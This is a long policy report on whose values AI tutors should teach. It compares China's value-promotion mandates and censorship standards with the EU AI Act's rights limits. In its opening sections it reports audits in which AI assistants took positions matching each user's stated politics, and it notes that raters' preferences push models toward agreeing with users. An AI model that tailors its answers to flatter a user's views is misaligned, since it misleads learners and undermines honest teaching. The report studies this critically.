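# Whose Values Should an AI Tutor Teach? State Mandates, Pluralism and User Choice

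## What an AI tutor is and how values get into it

An AI tutor is a system built on a large language model that explains material, sets practice, answers questions or gives feedback to a learner. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a huge body of earlier text. Children get access to AI tutors through general chatbots with a study setting, products that schools buy, and national programmes such as El Salvador's. Pupils can ask them about fractions, but also about history, politics, and right and wrong, where the answers express values, meaning judgements about what is good, who did wrong and which questions remain open. Governments have begun to make rules for those answers, and the rules differ widely between countries.

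Shen (2025), in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, distinguishes AI tutors from the support tools that schools use to grade multiple-choice tests or draw up timetables, and from the collaborative partners that help teachers plan lessons. A tutor talks with the learner one-to-one and fits its hints and explanations to the learner's replies. Teachers usually don't read its answers before the child does.

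*An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a small German system for pupils aged 14 to 16. It supports an online course called "Rettet die Bienen!" (Save the Bees!), which teaches programming through data about beehives. When a pupil types a question, the software searches the course files for relevant passages, and GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, writes the reply. If the pupil wants help with a task, the tutor starts with a hint and holds back the solution. Happe and colleagues did not train a model. They wrote a page of instructions for GPT-4o and supplied the course files, so most of what shapes the tutor's answers was in place before they began.

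### How a tutor differs from a textbook

The authors of a history textbook decide in advance which events to mention and in how many lines. A ministry can approve the result, a parent can read it, and every pupil in the class has the same page. A tutor has to answer questions that nobody planned. Three of them make useful tests, because they call for different kinds of answer:

- *What happened in Beijing on 3 and 4 June 1989?* Chinese troops fired on civilians as they cleared pro-democracy protesters from the centre of the city, and killed hundreds of people at the least. This is a matter of factual record, and one state suppresses it.
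- *Should abortion be legal?* Informed people disagree about this for moral reasons that no further fact would settle.
- *Was slavery wrong?* This is a moral question too, but a settled one. It was not always settled, and someone has to decide that it now belongs in a different class from abortion.

Answers also vary with the learner. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six general-purpose AI systems. The simulated users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking about topics such as abortion. OpenAI's GPT took a position with every user and matched it to that user's politics. xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. The study tested assistants rather than tutors, and the simulated users were not schoolchildren,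 but developers build tutors on the same kind of model. Two pupils could therefore get different answers to the same question.

An AI tutor has no single text to inspect. A model's reply to the same question varies from one attempt to the next, so finding out which views it expresses requires sampling many replies. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 political statements to measure how consistently a model agreed or disagreed. Even a careful sample goes out of date. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

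### The layers at which values enter

People who worry about the values in an AI model usually speak of bias. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) objects that bias means deviation from a standard, and that open conversation often has no standard. The paper prefers to ask what position a model's answers come from. It describes that position as built up in layers: the training text, the later tuning, the instructions, the application and the live conversation. It also distinguishes between the position of a model's makers, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour that results.

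For a tutor, it helps to divide the layers a little differently, by who influences each one. In the table, the developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the school, ministry or firm that offers it to learners.

| Layer | Who controls it | How easily it can differ by country |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer selects it; millions of writers, and some states, produce it | Hard to vary on purpose; varies by itself between languages |
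| Training on example answers and preferences | The developer, partly through hired raters | Possible, at the cost of a separate version of the model |
| Written rules for the model | The developer | Easy to redraft, slower to train in |
| System prompt | Mostly the deployer | Very easy: someone edits a paragraph |
| Curriculum material | The deployer, often under a ministry | Differs already |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the service | Very easy, by place or by language |

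Values first enter an AI tutor through its training data, and the best evidence on this concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text of the kind that developers train on, for wording from newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and items from a Communist Party study app. They found matches in more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were spread across the ordinary web, so a developer who filtered out official sites would miss them.

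Waight and colleagues then trained a small open model further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. For example, it denied that China is an autocracy, which the original model had agreed with. The experiment shows cause, but only in a small model. Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so the evidence there is indirect. In audits from 2023 and 2024, commercial models could complete distinctive state-media phrases from memory, and across 37 countries they portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of places with less media freedom. Messing, a co-author of the study, has since found that newer models complete the phrases at higher rates. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models,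 both Chinese and American, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. A tutor's account of June 1989 may therefore depend on the language of the question, without anyone having chosen that.

Ceron and colleagues counted between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the mostly English training data of three open models. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88).

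After this stage, a model only continues text, so the developer trains it again on examples of questions and good answers. The next step is preference training. Timoneda describes the usual method: human raters rank between four and nine answers to the same question, a second program learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the model until its answers score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one reason models tend to agree with users.

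The worked examples seem to matter more than the rankings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, repeatedly measured the stances of small open models during this second round of training. One set of examples, drawn from real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. A set of machine-written task instructions did not change neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Nobody had designed either set to teach a view on immigration. Standard preference training afterwards moved the probabilities on abortion by at most 0.13, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed the same values. Preference training did shift the model when the researchers built pairs that differed in values.

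This seems to conflict with the finding by Ceron and colleagues that most models already showed their stances before the second round of training and kept them through it. But they could examine the later training data for only one model, and those data leaned even further left than the web text, so they didn't push the model the other way. Most likely, web text sets a starting point that a developer can move, on purpose or by accident, with a fairly small set of examples.

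Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October) nearly covers all three test questions. Under it, the model should answer moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by setting out laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. The same rule seems to apply to abortion. If asked whether slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that slavery is wrong. For Tiananmen Square, OpenAI gives a sample answer that describes the protests, the massacre and the censorship that followed.

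OpenAI ranks these rules, and the rank determines who can override them. Nobody outside the company can override the top ranks, which mostly concern serious harm. Objectivity ranks lower, and a business that builds on the model can switch it off. In OpenAI's example, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action. The model complies, and the person asking may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), it promises that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change the language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Rules can also vary by age, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users from 13 to 17. Models may not follow all these rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes them up to three months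 ahead of its models, and that training can teach behaviour at odds with them.

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the learner's first message. The bee tutor's prompt tells it to reply in German, to guide pupils without giving solutions away, and to "only answer questions relevant to the course". Another deployer could use a few lines like these to require patriotism or balance. ChatGPT's study mode also began as a system prompt. According to *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI chose this method because it could revise the text quickly, and accepted some inconsistent behaviour in return. Quick revisions also make it harder to hold a tutor to account. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes to the prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" feature within one week, and notes that users generally cannot see such edits or their effects.

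Curriculum material is the part of an AI tutor most like a textbook, because an official can read and approve it. Happe and colleagues divided theirs into labelled tasks, hints, explanations and solutions, and instructed the tutor to use nothing else. They write that this eliminates invented answers, but their pilot measured how 13 students and teachers received the tutor, not whether it kept to the material. Even when the facts come from an approved file, the model still determines the wording and emphasis. Where ministries have their own curricula, this material differs by country. OpenAI, for example, has piloted a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula.

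The last layer consists of filters, separate programs that may block a question before the model receives it or alter or remove the answer before the learner sees it. An outsider can rarely tell whether a filter or training produced a response. Timoneda cites a test in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English, a gap that any of several layers could have produced.

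### What a refusal teaches

According to OpenAI's rules, refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", so by that standard a tutor that declines to answer is not neutral. Under the same rules, an answer to the question about Tiananmen Square fails if it changes the subject, or if it describes the square's monuments and parades but leaves out the killings. The second failure is worse for a pupil, who has no sign that anything is missing.

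Pupils can infer more from a refusal when it is selective. The bee tutor should decline all three test questions, along with questions about football, so a pupil learns only that the tool covers a narrow subject. A history tutor that discusses the French Revolution at length but refuses to talk about what happened in Beijing in 1989 gives the pupil reason to think the subject is improper or unimportant. Answering some learners but not others has a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude took a position on abortion 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else.

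Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. That suits a study of political stances, but in teaching, taking no position is very different from refusing to answer. A tutor that presents the strongest arguments on each side of the abortion debate and lets the pupil decide still teaches a lot. Treating slavery the same way would falsely teach that whether it was wrong is still an open question.

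### Three kinds of mandate

A value mandate is a legal or contractual requirement about which values a tutor's answers express, avoid or treat as open. It can take three forms:

- A **promotion mandate** names values that the tutor must uphold or teach.
- A **neutrality mandate** forbids the tutor to favour a side on contested questions.
- A **rights limit** leaves the content of teaching open but forbids certain treatment of learners, such as manipulating them.

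Chinese law mainly takes the first form and European Union law the third. American rules mostly require neutrality or apply to tutors through school curriculum laws.

A promotion mandate can dictate the tutor's answer to any of the test questions, or require it not to answer. A neutrality mandate affects the abortion question most, and its drafters have to define what counts as contested, or a cautious deployer may start presenting two sides of slavery. A rights limit would leave all three answers unchanged but govern how the tutor treats the child who asked. It also matters whom a mandate binds, because a school or ministry that rents a model can change the prompt, the course files and perhaps the filters, but not the developer's underlying training.

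## China: law that requires a tutor to promote set values

Of the three jurisdictions, China has the clearest legal requirement to promote set values. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Seven central government agencies, including the Ministry of Education, issued the measures jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 applies to an AI tutor because the tutor is a chatbot that the public can use, although the article is not specific to children or schools.

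The Measures don't list the values. The Communist Party did so in 2012, in three groups:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness

The Party decides what the required values mean. Democracy and freedom also appear in liberal constitutions, and few parents anywhere would object to a tutor that encouraged integrity and friendliness. But in official usage, democracy, for example, means a system under the Party's leadership.

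Article 4 then bars services from producing material that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Under other clauses, providers must take measures against discrimination and are asked to make their answers more accurate.

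Unlike a rule for schools, these duties apply directly to the companies behind a tutor. A company that supplies its model to other businesses through a programming interface counts as a provider, so both the model's developer and the firm that sells the tutor must comply. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it and correct the fault, for instance by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend a service and take technical measures against a foreign one. Schools and research institutions are exempt if they develop or use AI without offering it to the public. A school that built a tutor for its own pupils might qualify, although the Measures do not specify whether pupils are "the public". Even if the school were exempt, the Measures would normally apply to a commercial model used in its tutor.

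### How a developer shows compliance

A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should check. Its drafters include state institutes, universities and many of the companies that have to meet it, such as Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and iFlytek, which sells teaching software to schools.

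The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as content that violates core socialist values, and they closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31. The tests therefore treat the duty to uphold twelve values as a duty to avoid certain kinds of content, and they don't measure whether an answer would make a child more honest or patriotic.

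| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample before collection and another after it | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | None |
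| Answers to test questions | A bank of 2,000, with monthly updates; at least 1,000 drawn for each check | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of 500; at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | A bank of 500; at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark appear in the main text of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

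Developers start with the training data. They sample a website or dataset and drop it if too much of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers political risks as well as pornography and breaches of privacy. They may use foreign text but must combine it with domestic sources. This filtering would keep the state-media wording that Waight and colleagues found and remove much of the text that contradicts it.

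Developers then train the model on examples that human annotators have labelled for safety, and a reviewer has to approve every label. After training, assessors put the test questions to the model and count risks in its unfiltered answers, so a developer can't pass just by adding a keyword filter to an unchanged model. The model can still pass if up to a tenth of its answers fail.

The standard tests both whether a model refuses questions it should refuse and whether it answers questions it should answer. Without a limit on refusals, a developer could pass by training the model to avoid all political topics. The questions that a model must answer therefore cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. This is the closest the standard comes to requiring real promotion of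 set values, because the model has to discuss the political system without harming the nation's image.

The rules differ for specialised models, such as tutors for a single subject. Their developers can leave irrelevant topics out of the must-answer bank, but should then put them in the must-refuse bank. A mathematics tutor should therefore decline questions about Chinese history, much as the German bee tutor would.

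After release, the provider must monitor what users type, employ staff to watch over content, and test the model again after important updates. It must also announce a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. On a strict reading, a pupil who kept returning to a banned subject could lose access to the tutor.

A 2024 predecessor of the standard lists some risks that are widely recognised internationally, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents. The guidelines on questions about China's political system and history, however, are specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

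### The three test questions

The standard has no explicit rule about June 1989. Its main text allows a model to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and a pupil's plain question about what happened on a certain date is neither. But a truthful answer would probably count as harming the nation's image or undermining social stability. The developer can have the model refuse the question or train it to give the Party's account, in which the government put down a serious political disturbance. A later section covers audits of Chinese models, which show what developers do in practice. In either case the pupil doesn't learn that soldiers fired on civilians. The standard's accuracy requirement does little to prevent this, because it calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and censorship shapes mainstream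 perception.

A Chinese tutor has some freedom in discussing abortion, and could describe the law or set out several moral positions. Abortion is legal in China, none of the 31 risks concerns it, and the twelve values don't dictate a position on it. A state that requires tutors to promote set values fixes the answers to the questions that matter to it, and these may not be the questions that divide people elsewhere.

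A question about slavery looks easy for the tutor, because freedom, equality and justice all count against slavery, and a defence of it would probably fall under one of the discrimination risks. But if the pupil then asks about forced labour in Xinjiang, which the Chinese government denies, the nation's image is at stake again, and the tutor is as constrained as it was on the question about 1989.

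### What the education ministry has added

The Measures and the standard apply to chatbots in general. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which one of its committees published in May, covers schools. A companion guide covers lessons about AI.

The guide sets limits by age. Primary pupils should not use open-ended generation on their own, though their teachers may use it in class. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 may examine the logic of generated text to a moderate extent, and those in grades 10 to 12 may do exploratory work that draws on the technical principles. Local education departments should keep an updated "whitelist" of tools that schools can use.

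On values, the guide calls for AI use that is "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation". Most of its examples are practical, such as an AI study partner that finds gaps in a pupil's knowledge and picture books that let young children talk with characters from traditional and revolutionary culture. The advice is not always consistent. Teachers must not use AI to answer pupils' questions directly, but regions that are short of teachers can use AI-powered "digital teachers" to answer them.

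Practice is looser than the guide. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) describes a sixth-grader at a primary school in Shenyang who uses Doubao, a popular general-purpose chatbot, to check her mathematics. A strict reading of the guide would rule this out, but Xinhua, the state news agency, presents it as a sign of progress.

The guide is mainly about how schools use AI. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry and four other agencies issued in April 2026, sets out what the state intends to build by 2030. It gives the state a part in nearly every layer at which values enter a tutor:

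- **Training data.** The state will organise national collections of text for several fields, including "ideological and political education", the strand of Chinese schooling that teaches socialism, patriotism and the Party's ideas.
- **Training.** The state will organise the development of large models for each stage of education and strengthen their "value alignment". In AI research this term means training a model to act in line with human values. The plan doesn't define whose values, but its section on overall requirements begins with Xi Jinping Thought.
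- **Applications.** Developers are to produce "intelligent learning companions", as well as models made specially for ideological and political education.
- **Review.** A security review of education models is to ensure that their content is positive and healthy.

The plan also describes an immersive form of ideological and political education that is "available at all times". A learning companion that helps with homework every evening offers many more chances to introduce values than a textbook chapter on patriotism, which ends with the lesson. The plan also calls for digital records of each student's abilities and interests. It does not give learning companions a political task, but it covers them in the same paragraph as the ideological models.

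The newest document, from 30 November 2026, is about the learner. According to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), the ministry now requires local authorities to evaluate students on AI literacy, which includes values as one of four dimensions. Primary pupils should learn that AI cannot replace human judgement and that they shouldn't follow it blindly, 粟 (2026) reports in *教育部：引导小学生使用人工智能时不盲目听从或依赖其结果*.

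### Rules on companions and dependence

China also sets limits that protect users' rights. Since 15 July 2026, a separate set of interim measures has governed services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and remind users to take stock after two hours of continuous use. According to 环球网's commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, they may not offer minors a virtual relative or partner, and they need a guardian's consent before offering any other human-like service to a child under 14. These protective rules also have a political part, since the list of banned content given by 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, puts threats to national security and the socialist system before self-harm, harm to minors and emotional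 manipulation.

Learning services are exempt from these rules only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). That distinction may be hard to maintain, because the school guide has pupils confiding in an AI assistant about their anxieties and receiving comfort. A learning companion that remembers a child and consoles her after a bad exam is close to the services that the rules target, so its provider might need her parents' consent.

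### Which texts bind

The 2023 Measures and the 2026 rules on human-like services bind companies. The security standard is formally voluntary, because GB/T in its number marks a recommended standard. But its drafters wrote it to support the filing of services with the authorities, so a developer who ignores it takes a commercial risk. In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET says it is unclear how far the standard's more stringent measures can be enforced, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models.

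The school guide only makes recommendations, even where it uses the word "prohibited". The Action Plan instructs ministries and local governments, and it affects developers only once those bodies turn it into standards, purchasing rules or whitelists. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* notes that the ministry's white papers indicate priorities but impose no legal requirements and provide no money. Local governments pay about 85% of public education spending, so poor counties may never buy what the central government recommends.

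Guidance can still strongly influence a company that sells to schools. ChinaTalk describes an iFlytek contract in the city of Bengbu that covers 875 schools and 400,000 students. A firm with a contract that large has good reason to stay on the whitelist, whether or not the guidance behind it is legally binding.

### The case for moral formation

The official argument starts from the purpose of schools. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024) describes "cultivating moral people" as the fundamental task and lists it first among its requirements, ahead of innovation and technical skill. On this view, a tutor does part of a teacher's job, and teachers in China have always had to include moral education.

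A defender of the law can make a stronger argument than the ministry does. Children don't start out with considered values, so somebody has to help form them. A model trained on web text already favors some values, usually without anyone having chosen them, and a foreign model also reflects the preferences of a foreign company and its raters. If a tutor will pass on some values anyway, a government that publishes its list and is responsible for the schools seems a better source than chance or a private firm. A common list also keeps the teacher, the textbook and the tutor from contradicting one another, in village schools as well as in Shanghai.

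Protecting minors adds to the case. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Parents in any country would recognise the danger, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to limit them on its own.

These are good reasons for schools to teach values and for governments to protect children, but much weaker reasons for this particular mandate. Of the eight risks listed under core socialist values, violence, obscenity and ethnic hatred plausibly threaten children, while subversion and harm to the national image or social stability mainly threaten the state. A state could drop the ban on harming the nation's image and still keep every age limit and every rule on dependence.

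The mandate also conflicts with integrity, one of its own twelve values, because a tutor that hides the killings of 1989 does not teach history honestly. The standard applies the same political risks to an answer whether the user is seven, seventeen or a parent. A defender might argue that every curriculum leaves things out and that young children don't need to hear about massacres, but that would justify a rule based on age, not a uniform one.

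The ministry's advice on critical thinking has a similar problem. The ministry tells pupils to question what AI produces and to consult textbooks or authoritative sources. Pupils can catch a mistake in algebra this way, but they have nothing to check the tutor against when the state also keeps a subject out of textbooks and search results.

The mandate is also less open than its defender suggests. The twelve values are public, but their practical meaning depends on the keywords in the library and the questions in the must-refuse bank. The developer or an outside assessor compiles these, and the standard does not require anyone to publish them. Parents can't see which topics are off limits, and the school guide gives them a duty to supervise their children's use of AI but no say in the tutor's values.

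It is also uncertain whether a tutor can form character as the ministry hopes. The official texts cite no evidence that it can. The best-known study of a Chinese textbook reform (discussed in a later section) concerns political beliefs more than conduct.

Surveillance is a further objection. ChinaTalk reports that some pilot schools already use cameras to record pupils' expressions in class, though it says this is far from total monitoring. The Action Plan calls for student profiles built from large amounts of data. It doesn't propose recording pupils' political views, but a tutor that discusses politics with a child will collect them anyway. Pupils who suspect that someone reads their questions may stop asking awkward ones, even those the tutor is allowed to answer.

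## The European Union: law that protects rights and leaves the curriculum to member states

When negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that it "transposes European values to a new era". The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It refers to a list of values but does not require anyone to make an AI tutor promote them, whereas China's law requires chatbots to uphold the values it lists.

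### Values in the recitals, duties in the articles

An EU regulation begins with numbered recitals that explain its aims, followed by articles that create the legal duties. The AI Act mentions values mostly in the recitals. The strongest passage, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, calls it "vital" that AI and the rules for it develop in accordance with the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. *Recital 8*, on the European Commission's site, aims for an industry "creating AI systems in line with Union values".

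Article 2 names human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. It adds that pluralism, non-discrimination, tolerance, justice, solidarity and equality between women and men prevail in the member states. Five of these terms (freedom, democracy, equality, justice and the rule of law) are also among China's twelve core socialist values, and the two legal systems differ more in how they use their lists than in which values they name.

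Judges use recitals to interpret articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital has no binding force of its own and can't override an article. None of the Act's articles requires a chatbot's answers to express the Article 2 values. Article 40 comes closest, but it covers only the writing of technical standards, which should take account of international standards consistent with Union values. Recital 27 describes seven ethical principles, such as fairness and human oversight, as "non-binding" in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

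The Act's bans and safeguards do express values, as a defender of von der Leyen's phrase could point out. A ban on exploiting children rests on a belief in their dignity, and the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describe the banned practices as contradicting "certain Union values". The Act therefore requires companies and schools to respect some European values in how they treat people. In this report's terms, it is a set of rights limits, and a tutor could argue against EU membership in every history lesson without breaking it.

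### Bans that cover every tutor

Article 5 of the Act bans several practices, including the use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. These two bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

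The second ban fits some risks of tutoring well. A learning companion that plays on a lonely nine-year-old's feelings to keep her online all night could easily fall under it. A slanted history lesson fits much less well, because it changes what a pupil believes, whereas a court would need to find distorted behaviour and significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a tutor that quietly favoured one party, even though many parents would call that manipulation.

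Article 5 also forbids AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban would cover software that judged pupils' moods from classroom cameras, but not a tutor that inferred from a pupil's words that she was upset and consoled her.

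### When a tutor is high-risk

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, which companies may sell only if they meet extra requirements. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including four in education: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and watching for cheating in tests.

The second use matters most for tutors. Media and Learning (2026) quotes it as including evaluation "when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". On a plain reading, that covers almost every tutor, because a tutor evaluates each of the student's replies to decide what to explain next.

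The European Commission reads the text much more narrowly. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) separate summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve while learning. Only software that feeds into summative evaluation is high-risk. The draft expressly excludes "intelligent tutoring systems that provide personalised feedback and guidance". The Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

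Applied to tutors, the draft gives these results:

| What the tutor does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Helps a pupil who chose it herself, with no recognised certificate at the end | No |
| Gives hints in class and adjusts the difficulty of exercises | No |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses when deciding grades | Yes |
| Marks tests that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Recommends to the school whether a pupil belongs in a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
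| Watches pupils for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Averages marks that the teacher has already given | Usually not, under an exemption for narrow procedural tasks |

Whether a system falls into this category depends on the purpose for which the provider offers it. The Act's "provider" is whoever puts the finished product on the market under its own name, which may be a small firm that built its tutor on someone else's model. A provider can't avoid the category by giving a teacher the final decision, or by splitting the tutor and the grader into two modules that work together. The exemptions also don't apply if the system profiles pupils, which the European Commission notes that software of this kind often does.

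The draft isn't fully consistent. It mentions automatic steering of a pupil's next steps as one use of an evaluation, but then excludes adaptive systems that do a version of this. Under the third use, it also describes systems that choose the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" for a pupil next. A tutor that decides when a child moves from fractions to algebra does something very similar. Even final guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could apply the broader wording of Annex III.

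The provider of a high-risk tutor must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. These duties don't determine what the tutor should teach. The draft includes values among the learning outcomes that a system might evaluate. Software that graded a pupil's civic attitudes would therefore be high-risk, but the Act has no rule about which attitudes deserve a good mark. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives some protection because it forbids discrimination on grounds of political opinion, so a system that marked essays down for opposing abortion, or for defending it, would be hard to justify.

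A public school must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies and to private ones that provide public services. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it affects, what harm it might do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The 2026 amendments let them refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. A careful school could use the rights assessment to examine whether a tutor respects pupils' freedom of thought and their parents' convictions, both of which the Charter protects.

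Software that marks pupils' spelling tests needs such an assessment, but a tutor that discusses abortion and history with them all year and never grades them does not. The drafters were worried about pupils' prospects. In explaining the education category, the European Commission refers to the course of a person's education and career and their ability to earn a living, and doesn't mention influence on a child's beliefs. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 56* does include critical thinking and participation in democracy among the reasons to use AI in schools.

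### The dates now in force

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The EU therefore has no equivalent yet to China's numerical pass marks.

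According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation, the dates that matter for tutors are now:

- 2 February 2025: the bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion recognition began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement of those bans began, along with transparency rules, under which a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.
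- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules for education begin, and with them the fundamental rights assessment.
- 2 August 2030: high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply even if they were on the market before December 2027.

A high-risk tutor that reaches the market before December 2027 is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption ends in 2030 for products meant for public authorities but has no end date for others. Replacing the underlying model would plausibly count as a significant change, but editing the system prompt might not, even if the new prompt changed the tutor's values.

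### Who decides what children learn

The EU could not legally have written a common values curriculum into the Act. Article 165 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves "the content of teaching" to the member states and rules out harmonising their education laws. The Act rests on a different article, which lets the EU set common rules for products in its single market. The European Commission therefore does not treat a country's powers over education as an obstacle to classifying a tutor as high-risk.

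Value mandates in Europe therefore come from national law, and some are promotion mandates. Bavaria's constitution lists reverence for God among the highest aims of education, along with respect for human dignity and openness to everything true, good and beautiful. It also requires schools to raise pupils in the spirit of democracy and love of the Bavarian homeland. Under France's education code, the school's first mission, besides passing on knowledge, is to have pupils share the values of the Republic.

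France has gone further on one of the three test questions. A 2001 law recognises slavery and the Atlantic slave trade as crimes against humanity and requires school programmes to give them a substantial place. A 2005 law required programmes to recognise the positive role of the French presence overseas, especially in North Africa. Historians and teachers protested, and the government repealed that clause in 2006. A tutor that followed French law would have had to change its account of the empire twice in about a year.

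None of these texts mentions AI. They affect an AI tutor when a ministry writes them into a contract or a teacher uses the software to teach the syllabus. Professional norms can also restrain them. Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus, for example, is a set of principles against imposing opinions on pupils.

### The limit set by the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights limits national freedom over teaching. It is a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and a court in Strasbourg applies it. Under Article 2 of its first protocol, which every EU member has ratified, a state that provides teaching must respect parents' right to have their children taught in line with the parents' "religious and philosophical convictions". Three cases define what this means in a classroom.

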